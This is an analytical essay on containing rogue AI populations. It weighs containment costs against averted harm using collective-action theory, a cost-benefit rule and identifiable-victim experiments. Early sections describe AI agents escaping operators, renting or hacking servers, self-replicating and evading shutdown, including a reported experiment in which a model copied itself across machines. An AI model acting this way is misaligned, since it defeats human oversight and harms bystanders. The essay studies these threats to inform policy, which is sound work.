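# Visible costs and unseen benefits of containing rogue AI

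## Rogue AI, containment and the claim to be tested

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to control it. A rogue AI population is a group of many copies of such a system that keep themselves running on computers they rent, buy or break into. Containment means any measure that stops or limits a rogue AI, from suspending one account to shutting down infrastructure such as a power grid.

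Containment itself causes damage. When a company withdraws a model, its customers' software stops working, and when a government cuts a network, hospitals on that network lose their connection. These losses are the containment cost, and much of it falls on bystanders, people and firms that did not cause the incident. The averted harm, meaning the harm that the measure prevented, is much harder to see because it never happened. Analysts can only estimate it from a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the measure.

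Societies might act against rogue AI too weakly and too late, allowing it to establish itself. That would be under-response, which means doing less than is justified by a fair weighing of the burdens of containment against the harm it is expected to prevent. Over-response means doing more than that weighing justifies, and fear of AI could plausibly produce it. Reluctance to act does not by itself prove either, because it can be justified, as when a government refuses to cut off a city's power over a minor incident.

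### How a rogue AI population would arise

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, gave the scenario its present form in its *Rogue Replication Threat Model* of November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI developers were already familiar with the component abilities, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists as resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement. The paper notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted threat models of this kind in their safety evaluations.

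In a rogue AI scenario, an agent escapes its operator's control, pays for computing power or breaks into someone's server, and installs a working copy of itself there. The copy then does the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the end state as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and that no party has the authority to shut down everywhere.

An AI can go rogue because people release it, even if it never tries to escape. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known forecast *AI 2027*, the first wave begins when a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately set it loose with starting money and an instruction to earn more. Many of the resulting agents still pass their earnings to the people who launched them, but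 the scenario counts them as rogue because nobody can control them. People already argue over the label. Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker who objected that the agents in an incident at Anthropic had only done what humans told them to do. But an agent can follow its original instruction and still be impossible to call back.

Air and colleagues argue that once an agent spreads, there is no single off switch, because defenders must disable every copy. A population split into dozens or hundreds of separately hidden cells would give the police the same trouble that hacker networks give them now. This argument concerns persistence and doesn't establish how large the population would get or how much damage it could do. Roughly human-level rogue AIs could be difficult to eliminate completely and still be unable to threaten a government, particularly if the legal owners of most advanced chips start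 guarding those chips more closely.

Air and colleagues also tested the copying step. They gave a freely downloadable model one instruction on one machine, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had copied itself in turn onto three more machines in different countries, without human intervention. The test was easier than spreading across the open internet would be, because the researchers had built each target with a single easy weakness and no defences, and they supplied its address. On the open internet, the agent would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model, and the researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle. The test also didn't show whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to. The researchers report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although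 the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

As of December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment from full escape. AI agents had done the first two by December, most prominently in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but full escape remained hypothetical. In October, Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) described an attack agent that planned its own break-ins, but criminals had built it and were running it for their own ends. When outages hit Microsoft, a US aviation regulator and a large bank in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's guess that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue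 AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

A population of rogue AIs that hid well would not make the news, so the absence of reports is weak evidence against small or quiet populations. It is stronger evidence against the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, which describes about 100,000 rogue instances operating by November 2026, many of them committing conspicuous crimes.

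### The ladder of containment measures

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers the most explicit scheme for matching measures to incidents. It has three severity classes, which differ in how far the response restricts critical infrastructure. Class 0 incidents call for no restriction beyond a single facility. Class 1 incidents justify serious restrictions on data centres, networks or autonomous robots. Class 2 incidents justify a widespread emergency shutdown, including of power and industrial production.

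Gruetzemacher focuses on catastrophes and does not discuss the mildest measures, such as suspending a customer's account. These fit at the bottom of Class 0. The full ladder is below, and who bears the costs on the lower rungs is inferred from how such services work.

| Measure | Class | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | 0 | The account holders, including innocent ones caught by mistake |
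| Withdrawing a model | 0 | Every customer who relies on it, and the developer, which loses revenue |
| Isolating or closing one data centre | 0 | Its operator and the other firms whose work runs there |
| Closing computing clusters or whole cloud regions | 1 | Businesses and public services across the region, and their own customers |
| Cutting or segmenting networks | 1 | Anyone who depends on the connection, including through supply chains |
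| Disabling or recalling autonomous robots | 1 | Their operators, and the people whom the robots serve |
| Shutting down power and production | 2 | Almost everyone, through medical care, food and water |

The classes are based on infrastructure, not the number of people hurt. Withdrawing a popular model closes no facility, but it may disrupt more people than closing a data centre. The lowest class is therefore more useful for testing how societies weigh costs than its label suggests.

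Gruetzemacher also expects a gap in the middle of the ladder. An incident too large for one data centre probably involves many cooperating or scattered copies, so the authorities would probably have to jump from closing one facility to closing a great many. A rogue AI population fits this description. Gruetzemacher calls it an "ARA swarm" (for autonomous replication and adaptation). Its agents have modest ability but are spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, and are collectively hard to eradicate. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Copies on household devices would not, so the authorities could shut down the network, with all the harm that causes, and still leave part of the population running.

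Gruetzemacher proposes a roughly proportional rule for escalation, in which a class of measures becomes warranted when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the measures would do. The bar for Class 2 is extremely high because the shutdown could harm billions of people, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose power altogether.

The measures also have to last. Containment in this scheme only halts the AI. If services resume before a separate step, threat neutralisation, has eliminated it, the surviving copies start again. A contained AI might well show no activity, and Gruetzemacher concedes that restoring the disabled infrastructure would then be very tempting. Each extra day of shutdown would cause new, obvious losses, with no sign of the danger that justified them.

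For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt a stock exchange when prices collapse. They trip at a preset threshold, so they need no one's permission at the time. An AI that works against its controllers calls instead for deliberate steps, with more senior officials authorising each one. A rogue AI population mostly belongs in this second category, so containing it would depend on officials being willing to authorise those steps.

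### The claim in six steps

The pessimistic argument can now take a form that evidence can confirm or damage.

1. Containment costs are concentrated and visible. They fall quickly, on people and firms that anyone can name.
2. Averted harm is diffuse and hypothetical. It is spread over many people, and nobody can observe it.
3. Officials and firms respond mainly to what is visible.
4. Organised interests that would lose from containment add pressure against it.
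5. Delay lets a rogue AI population grow, which makes removal more expensive.
6. Under-response is therefore the default, and it ends in entrenchment.

A rogue AI population is entrenched when it has become so large or so useful that society will not accept the losses from removing it. Gruetzemacher uses "entrenchment" more narrowly, for how deeply an AI has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. But a population can become entrenched without controlling anything critical, if enough people profit from it or if the only effective measure against it is ruinous. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline* scenario, rogue AIs become entrenched within months, because eliminating them all would mean closing most data centres, which governments judge economically unfeasible.

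Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Records of the AI withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 show who complained and what they lost, and the law on mass account suspensions sets out what a provider owes to the people it cuts off. Compensation schemes also matter, because they can spread a concentrated loss across all taxpayers or all firms in an industry. The premise describes the lower and middle rungs best, because at the top the containment cost is widely spread.

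Premise 2 is difficult to test because the important numbers are forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If precautions prevent this, no one will be able to verify the figure. Researchers can partly address this problem by studying conventional botnets. Police and companies have taken down many of them, and researchers can compare the volume of attacks before and after. The harm averted by these takedowns is therefore not entirely hypothetical, though it may still be diffuse.

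The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Gruetzemacher relies on something close to it in arguing that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable, but presents this as a reasonable assumption, not a finding. Relevant evidence includes experiments on whether people give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one, voting records that show whether electorates reward prevention, and crisis exercises in which officials have to choose. Even if all of this evidence supported the premise, the pessimistic conclusion would still be uncertain, because the harm from a rogue AI can be visible too. Once an attack has identifiable victims, the same tendency to respond to visible harm favours action, perhaps too much of it. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* includes a public panic and anti-AI protests of more than 50,000 people. Opinion surveys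 help to show whether the visible harm from a rogue AI or the visible costs of containing it would move the public more.

The obvious tests of premise 4 are lobbying records and the behaviour of users who resist losing an AI they value. In the fictional timeline, cloud providers earn so much from renting computers to rogue AIs that they oppose strict identity checks on customers. Someone at one provider discovers a rogue AI and sells access to it, because reporting it to the authorities would probably lead to confiscation without payment. These examples show who would have a reason to behave this badly, but they are not evidence that real firms would do so.

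Premise 5 can only be tested indirectly, through technical experiments, because no rogue AI population is known to exist. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one doubling an hour, ten days would allow 240 doublings, more than any supply of machines could absorb. The size of the population would therefore soon depend on how many suitable computers it could buy or break into, rather than on copying speed. Delay could still make containment harder before the population reached that limit. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after an escape in which a capable AI still relies on a few identifiable computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection or earn money more efficiently would displace the rest, so late responders would face a population that is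 harder to contain as well as larger. But defenders also gain from delay if they use the time to tighten access to chips and learn to recognise rogue activity.

The conclusion follows from the first five premises only if the pressures against containment also outweigh those in favour, in most cases and for long enough. Experts disagree about whether society would act in time. The argument also assumes that only the AI can change how much harm its removal would do. Gruetzemacher's main practical proposal is to prepare for a shutdown with food reserves, more robust medical supply chains and backup power, so that it does less harm and officials have less reason to refuse it. With these preparations, a country might still be able to remove an AI population that would otherwise be entrenched.

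## Why concentrated costs can defeat larger diffuse benefits

Suppose that copies of a rogue AI are hiding among 100,000 accounts at a cloud company, and nobody can tell which ones. Suspending all of them would cost the account holders $2,000 each, or $200 million in total. It would also spare a country of 330 million people an expected $600 million of damage, about $1.80 a person. The pessimistic argument concerns cases like this hypothetical one, where the total benefit is three times the cost but each account holder has about 1,100 times as much at stake as each person the suspension protects. A government that simply added up gains and losses would order the suspension, but a real government might not, for several reasons.

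### Who organises and who doesn't

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave the classic economic explanation of why small groups so often beat large ones in politics. It starts from collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to obtain them. Averted harm is one such good. A resident who spends an hour writing to a minister in favour of the suspension can gain at most $1.80 from it, and she gains the same amount if she stays silent and other people write. Olson concluded that self-interested members of a large group will not act in their common interest, even when they agree on what it is, unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward that only contributors receive.

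Larger groups find it harder to act in their shared interest for three reasons. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to justify doing the work themselves, and organising is harder because more people have to communicate and bargain. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Intermediate groups are small enough for members to notice when someone doesn't contribute, and they may or may not succeed in providing the good.

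The 330 million residents are a latent group, and by Olson's test the 100,000 account holders are too. Getting the whole suspension lifted would help all of them, and one more signature on a petition would hardly change the odds. But an account holder who loses $2,000 will gladly spend an hour on an appeal to recover her own account, because that benefit goes to her alone. Journalists and officials would notice the thousands of separate complaints that result, but the account holders would not form a lobby.

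Companies would be more likely to lobby. Olson attributed much of the political strength of business to the small number of firms in most industries, and he cited a count in which 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. A large firm whose interest nobody else shares does not need to organise with anyone. The cloud company in the example, the AI's developer or a single customer with millions at stake might be in this position.

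Olson also saw limits to this power. Particular industries win tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole is a latent group, with no special advantage on questions that divide a whole country. A cloud company would therefore have most influence when a suspension looks like a technical matter between itself and a regulator, and less when newspapers cover it every day. Voting is another exception, because it takes so little effort that many people do it without calculating the return. The 330 million residents will not lobby for containment, but they could vote for a government that carries it out, if voters reward prevention at all.

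The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* reports that he developed this classification fully in a 1980 book, and that his students had gone into government agencies as research for the book to test the theory that industries "capture" their regulators, which he thought was misguided. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) lists the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in this table apply them to rogue AI and are not Wilson's.

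| | Diffuse costs | Concentrated costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse benefits** | Majoritarian politics: a general tax to pay for emergency reserves | Entrepreneurial politics: suspending the 100,000 accounts |
| **Concentrated benefits** | Client politics: lifting the suspension | Interest-group politics: making cloud companies compensate suspended customers |

The word "entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who has to rouse a public that has no lobby of its own. Measures of this kind can pass with such a champion. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's scheme as a classification of changes in policy, which would include lifting a suspension. That change needs no champion, because it gives the account holders a concentrated benefit and spreads the renewed risk over everyone. Containment would then be politically hard to start and easy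 to stop. This is at most a tendency. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns that the typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes, because influence also depends on when and where an issue comes up and who raises it.

### Victims with names, and successes that nobody sees

Olson's residents may reasonably do nothing even when they know exactly what the suspension is worth to them. The economist Thomas Schelling described another cause, which works through sympathy. In a 1968 essay, he imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and he expected many people to send small donations. He thought few would give anything if they heard instead that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die as a result.

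Economists use the term "statistical lives" for the lives that the better hospitals would save. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives the example of a programme expected to save ten lives in a population of 100,000. Nobody can say in advance which ten, so each person's probability of dying falls by one in ten thousand. Often nobody can say afterwards either. A writer in The Conversation observes that everyone in need of health care has a name, but that he cannot name one person who will certainly benefit from a preventive policy. Similarly, the suspended account holders can be named, but the people whom the suspension protects are never identified. Schelling's girl was a thought experiment, but later researchers have tested how strong the tendency is.

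Public health has a related problem that doesn't involve sympathy. In *Strategy of prevention*, the epidemiologist Rose (1981) called it the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose explained that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In figures he later used, mothers under 30 were individually the least likely to have a child with Down's syndrome, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected children. Mothers of 40 and over, at far higher risk, had only 13% of the affected children. A measure that aims to prevent most cases therefore has to involve many people who would have been fine without it.

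Rose had in mind measures such as seat belts and immunisation, where the people who bear the burden also benefit. The closest match for rogue AI is requiring every cloud customer to prove their identity, so that an AI cannot easily rent computers. Each customer loses a little time in return for a slightly safer world. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* concludes from Rose's paradox that participants may find such measures unrewarding and public support may be weak. The mass suspension fits less well, because 100,000 people bear nearly all the burden and receive almost none of the benefit.

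People often confuse Rose's idea with the preparedness paradox, the tendency of successful prevention to make the danger look exaggerated afterwards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people used Rose's term for the complaint that restrictions had been pointless because the predicted wave of infections never came. Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew the $1.80 figure was correct, because it is a small sum. The preparedness paradox is a mistake about evidence that arises only after a measure has worked.

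In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that reduced ozone-depleting chemicals, helped avert the disaster predicted by 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer. One critic of Tabarrok's work had nonetheless cited those warnings as an example of a predicted disaster that did not happen. Tabarrok argues that such success can erode trust and make it harder to take the necessary measures in the next emergency.

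Sceptics might have a better case about rogue AI than they had about ozone. Suppose the $600 million in the example reflects a 2% chance of serious harm. In 98 cases out of 100, nothing serious would have happened even if the company had left every account running, so a critic who later calls the suspension unnecessary will usually be right. But the critic would be wrong to conclude that the decision was bad, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that fire insurance was a waste. This mistake is hard to correct from experience because a year without serious harm is almost equally likely whether the true probability was 2% or 0.2%.

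### A rule for when to contain

The expected averted harm is the product of three quantities. Let p be the probability of serious harm if nobody acts, H the size of that harm, and r the share of it that containment would avert. If C is the containment cost, a decision-maker who weighs every dollar equally follows a simple rule:

Contain if p × r × H > C.

In the example p is 2%, H is $50 billion and r is 0.6, which gives the $600 million of expected averted harm against a C of $200 million. To represent the pull of visible losses, give visible cost a weight a, and hypothetical harm a weight b. Containment then happens only if

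b × p × r × H > a × C.

Schelling's effect would alter these weights through an official's own sympathies, and Olson's lobbies would alter them through pressure. Only the ratio a/b matters. Because the benefit here is three times the cost, an official will under-respond if the ratio exceeds 3. They can reach that threshold without extreme prejudice, by inflating visible costs by half and discounting hypothetical harm by half.

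The same bias can also be described as requiring more evidence before acting. An unbiased decision-maker would suspend the accounts once p passed about 0.67%, while one with an a/b ratio of 3 would wait until p passed 2%. If the expected harm were 20 times the containment cost, a ratio of 3 would not change the decision. The theory therefore predicts under-response mainly when the expected harm moderately exceeds the containment cost. If a/b is below 1, the same rule can produce over-response.

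An official's refusal to contain an AI does not show which weights the official used. An official who honestly puts p at 0.5% should refuse, and so should one who thinks r is too low. For example, copies of the AI running at other companies would survive the suspension. If that reduced r to 0.1, the expected averted harm would be $100 million, half the cost.

Giving extra weight to concentrated losses is not always a bias. Losing $2,000 can put a person in real difficulty, while hardly anyone would notice $1.80. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes a possible clash in health policy between protecting the vulnerable and doing the most good, and a similar concern could justify a ratio above 1. The suspension would still be right if a fair ratio were 1.5, but refusing it would be right if the ratio were 4. Compensation would remove much of the reason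 for a higher ratio, and $200 million is only about 61 cents for each of 330 million people.

### What delay does to the sum

Now suppose that officials hesitate while more businesses come to depend on the services that the rogue AI has occupied. The containment cost doubles to $400 million and then to $800 million, while the expected averted harm stays at $600 million. At $400 million an unbiased decision-maker would still act, but any a/b above 1.5 is now enough to prevent action. At $800 million even an unbiased decision-maker would decline, and the AI is entrenched. Only the earlier refusals were under-responses, because at $800 million containment costs more than the harm it is expected to avert.

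This step assumes that the benefit stays fixed as the cost rises. But a rogue AI population that has spread widely enough to quadruple the containment cost (C) could probably also do more damage (H). If H grows as fast as C, the benefit stays at three times the cost however long officials wait, and an unbiased decision-maker would always act. A pessimist can reply that r will fall as the population spreads, because defenders have to disable every copy. If r halves each time C and H double, the benefit stays fixed while the cost rises, so waiting again leads to entrenchment.

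| Situation | C | H | r | Expected averted harm | Unbiased decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.6 | $600 million | Contain |
| Only the cost grows | $800 million | $50 billion | 0.6 | $600 million | Decline |
| Harm grows as fast as cost | $800 million | $200 billion | 0.6 | $2.4 billion | Contain |
| Harm keeps pace but containment works less well | $800 million | $200 billion | 0.15 | $600 million | Decline |

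Nobody has measured how fast any of these quantities would grow.

Delay can be the better choice if it brings information. Suppose a short investigation would settle whether the 2% danger is real, but would double the containment cost to $400 million. Officials would then pay that cost only if the danger were real. The expected gain from waiting is 2% of $29.6 billion ($30 billion in averted harm minus the containment cost), or $592 million, compared with a net gain of $400 million from suspending the accounts at once. Waiting is better as long as containment could still avert more than 68% of the harm after the investigation. Real investigations rarely give certainty, and an AI trying to survive could use the time to hide, so the advantage would be smaller and might vanish. Still, an official who asks for another day is not necessarily giving in to the account holders.

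### Drug approval and the reversed asymmetry

The people a restriction hurts are sometimes hard to identify. When a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the injured patients can be identified, but when it holds back a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and often nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. By the same reasoning that leads us to expect too little containment of rogue AI, we should therefore expect regulators to be too cautious about approving drugs.

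The origin of modern US drug law fits this prediction. Critics had attacked the drug industry's prices and advertising in congressional hearings, but the hearings alone would probably not have produced a law. Then the drug thalidomide caused an epidemic of severe birth deformities, nearly all of them in Europe, and Congress unanimously passed the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked before they could sell it. This was entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense, since one industry bore the costs and patients in general benefited, and the harm to identifiable victims prompted Congress to act.

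Approvals of drugs based on new chemical compounds fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) attributed a marked reduction in innovation to the cost of complying with the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated that patients lost far more by going without effective new drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. *Reason*'s *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile sympathetic to deregulation, reported his estimate of the net cost as $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

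These findings are consistent with the theory but do not establish it. Peltzman evaluated a rule requiring proof that drugs work and did not measure whether fear of visible victims made officials too strict. The number of new drugs could also have fallen for other reasons, so later economists used British companies as a comparison group.

Peltzman's general concern about the harm caution can do has held up in some later cases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and that the gains to consumers outweighed the weaker incentives to innovate. It also finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, which was an exception to the predicted caution. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Tabarrok argued that the FDA's risk aversion led to deaths during the pandemic, but that it managed to improvise during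 Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate vaccines. By then the disease had visible victims, so delay no longer looked safe.

A rival explanation for excessive caution over drugs is that officials may fear blame for what they do more than for what they fail to do. Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) lists fear of blame among the incentives that produced an inadequate response to Covid-19. Refusing to approve a drug and refusing to suspend accounts are both ways of not acting, so this explanation and the one based on visible victims predict the same behaviour in both cases. Their predictions differ once a rogue AI has attacked and its victims have appeared on television. Officials should then contain the AI readily, perhaps too readily, if visibility drives their decisions, but they should still hesitate if fear of blame for acting does. The 1962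 amendments support the visibility explanation, because Congress acted almost overnight once there were victims to point to.

For AI, the visible victims would change over time. Before a model is released, nobody depends on it, and the people it would benefit can't be individually identified. A regulator who had to approve the release would, much like the FDA, have a reason to refuse too often. After release, the customers who would lose the model are easy to identify, which favours leaving it running. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest between a model's release and the first attack whose victims the public can see.

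## Experiments on identified and statistical victims

Much of the psychological support for the idea that officials respond mainly to visible losses comes from research on charitable giving. Psychologists turned Schelling's story of the sick girl into a testable claim, called the identifiable victim effect, that people help a specific known person more than an equally needy person who is unknown or only a statistic. If the effect is real and large, officials are likely to give more weight to suspended account holders than to the strangers whom the suspension protects.

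### Experiments that found the effect

A name or photograph also tells donors a victim's sex or rough age, so donors may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by giving donors no personal details. In a laboratory game with 76 students, everyone received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs by drawing an unlucky card. Each of the others could share their $10 with one loser, known only by a number. Students who drew that number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who decided before drawing gave $2.12.

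They then tested the idea on 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places. Each person earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then read an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. The appeal described four families. Some people read that the charity had already chosen one of the families, and others read that it would choose one, but nobody was told which family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't.

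This experiment resembles a mass suspension more closely than most later ones do, because the cloud company already knows which accounts it is suspending, even if no newspaper has interviewed any of the account holders.

In the better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university $5 each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Half of them first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Without the lesson, people who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave an average of $2.83, and people who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to the girl to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

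That would be fairly good news for containment, because an official with time to think might give visible victims less extra weight, even if she felt no more for the invisible ones. If these donations roughly measure the weights a and b, their ratio was 2.4 before the lesson and 1.1 after it. In the two 2003 experiments it was 1.6 and 1.3. All four ratios are below the 3 that would have blocked the suspension in the earlier example, although the $5 limit on donations may have lowered some of them.

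### Larger samples, smaller effects

A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results on identified victims and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and how much people gave. Identification was therefore associated with a quarter of one percent of the variation in giving (r²).

Even that figure may be too high because of publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, and experiments that find nothing often stay unpublished. If twenty teams test an effect that doesn't exist, on average one of them will get a statistically significant result by chance, and a reader who sees only that result will believe in the effect. The meta-analysis found little sign of publication bias, but Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed its studies and found moderate evidence of it, along with an average r of only .002. The three studies best able to detect an effect had all found almost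 nothing, including one with 12,802 participants and an r of .004.

Maier, Wong and Feldman also reported a Bayes factor of 14.93 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about 15 times as probable if identification makes no difference as if it does. A reader who initially gave each possibility a 50% chance should end up about 94% confident that there is no average effect.

They also reran the experiment with the little girl, using a modified design. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as the only replication attempt so far, and as a failure. The estimated effect was zero, and the margin of error ruled out an effect explaining more than about 0.3% of the variation in giving. The atlas's separate entry for the new study, FORRT's *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, lists no attempt to repeat it yet.

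Another classic result also failed to replicate. In 2005, the psychologists Kogut and Ritov reported from an experiment with 120 participants that people offered most when they read about a single sick child with a name, an age and a photograph, and less for a group of eight or for children without those details. In 2024, another team repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 passed checks for attention and other criteria, and asked how much of an imagined $5 they would give towards a life-saving drug. Neither identifying the children nor reducing eight to one made a detectable difference to the money offered or to the distress and sympathy people reported. The sample was large enough to detect an effect far weaker than the original.

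Unlike these studies, *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) measured support for public policy as well as donations. Its first experiment, with 924 Americans, used appeals for poor single mothers that featured one named woman, five named women, statistics about millions, or the statistics together with one woman. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate and whether they supported three bills in Congress, two to fund help for such mothers and one to cut a food programme. The number of women in the appeal made no significant difference to donations or to support for the bills. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, also found no significant difference between one victim and many.

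Hart and colleagues also point out that the experiment with the little girl could have misled, because people might simply have preferred the better appeal. Hers had a picture, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points with none of these, and it covered adults as well as children. In earlier research that Hart and colleagues review, statistics sometimes won more support for policies than individual stories did. Americans who saw poverty presented as a national problem supported welfare programmes more than those who saw one poor person, perhaps because a single case leads people to blame the person. If people react to containment the same way, a news report about one suspended customer could lead viewers to ask what she had done wrong.

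### When an effect still appears

The evidence that identified victims evoke stronger feelings is better than the evidence that they attract larger gifts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Personal details about a child strengthened participants' feelings but did not raise the amounts they said they would give. In one study, participants offered less in response to a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer than to a description of the hospital's work.

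These offers were hypothetical, as were those in the replication with 2,003 people, and a defender of the effect can object to the results on that ground. *Compassion Fade*, a 2014 article on why a single child attracts the most help, stresses that Kogut and Ritov passed real contributions on to children who needed cancer treatment. But the 2016 meta-analysis found no significant difference in the size of the effect between actual gifts and stated intentions.

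In that meta-analysis, the effect of identifying victims depended on how many were identified. The average r was .10 when the appeal identified one person and −.09 when it identified a group, so identifying a group may even have reduced help. *Compassion Fade* suggests that people see an individual as a coherent whole and think about them more closely than they think about a group. The effect was most reliable in appeals for money that showed a photograph of one child in poverty who bore little responsibility for their situation. However, of the 15 possible conditions tested, only the number of identified victims made a statistically significant difference, so the evidence for the other conditions is tentative.

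The negative conclusion does not apply to Small and Loewenstein's two experiments. The meta-analysis excluded them because it did not count their recipients as victims of serious harm, so the reanalysis did not cover them either. Their finding that it matters whether someone has already chosen the recipient is therefore still open, but it depends on small samples and, in the field study, on a result of borderline statistical significance.

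Containment mostly lacks the conditions that favour the effect. Suspended account holders are a large group, mostly adults and companies, and few would look as helpless as a hungry child. The effect is more likely to matter if the media find one exceptional case, such as a sick child whose hospital has lost its network.

### From gifts to shutdowns

A donor usually considers one appeal at a time, but an official deciding on a shutdown has to weigh the people it would hurt against the people it would protect. Experimental results change when people compare options in this way. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies with 9,187 participants, who judged medical projects singly or in pairs. Some had to choose one project from a pair. Where the table gives two percentages, they come from two separate studies.

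| First option | Second option | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identified patients | 3 unidentified patients | 73% and 65% |
| 1 identified patient | 3 unidentified patients | 13% and 13% |
| 4 patients, all of those in need | 6 patients out of 100 in need | 46% |
| 6 patients now | 6 patients in a year | 99% |
| 4 patients now | 6 patients in a year | 80% |

Identification worked as a tie-breaker. Most people favoured the identified patients when the numbers were equal, but only 13% would save one of them at the expense of three others. The ratio is the same as in the suspension of the 100,000 accounts, where the expected benefit was three times the harm. If most people gave visible victims enough extra weight to block that suspension, most would have chosen to save the one identified patient.

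People who saw only one of the two projects gave an average rating of 73 out of 100 to the one that helped all four patients in need, and 44 to the one that helped six. Among those who had to choose between the projects, slightly more than half preferred to save six. This matters for containment because its costs also fall on a small group. An official who hears only complaints from customers might therefore decide differently from one whose briefing presents those customers alongside the people containment protects.

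Delay affected people's choices much more than identification did. Four in five people chose to treat four patients now rather than six in a year, which implies that they gave a present patient at least one and a half times the weight of a future one. Because the costs of containment usually come before the benefits, officials could under-respond even if names and faces had no effect on them. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a year leaves time for other help to arrive. The future patients in the experiment were certain to benefit, whereas the harm from a rogue AI might never occur. Officials might discount that harm further, by more than its low probability justifies.

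Charity experiments also don't involve imposing a loss. A donor who gives nothing leaves a stranger no worse off, but an official who suspends an account takes something away from its holder, so the official may be more reluctant to act than the experiments suggest. Identification can also work against a wrongdoer. Small and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified offender than at an unidentified one, and punished the identified one more. A rogue AI known by name might attract similar anger, which would make containment more popular and could make it excessive.

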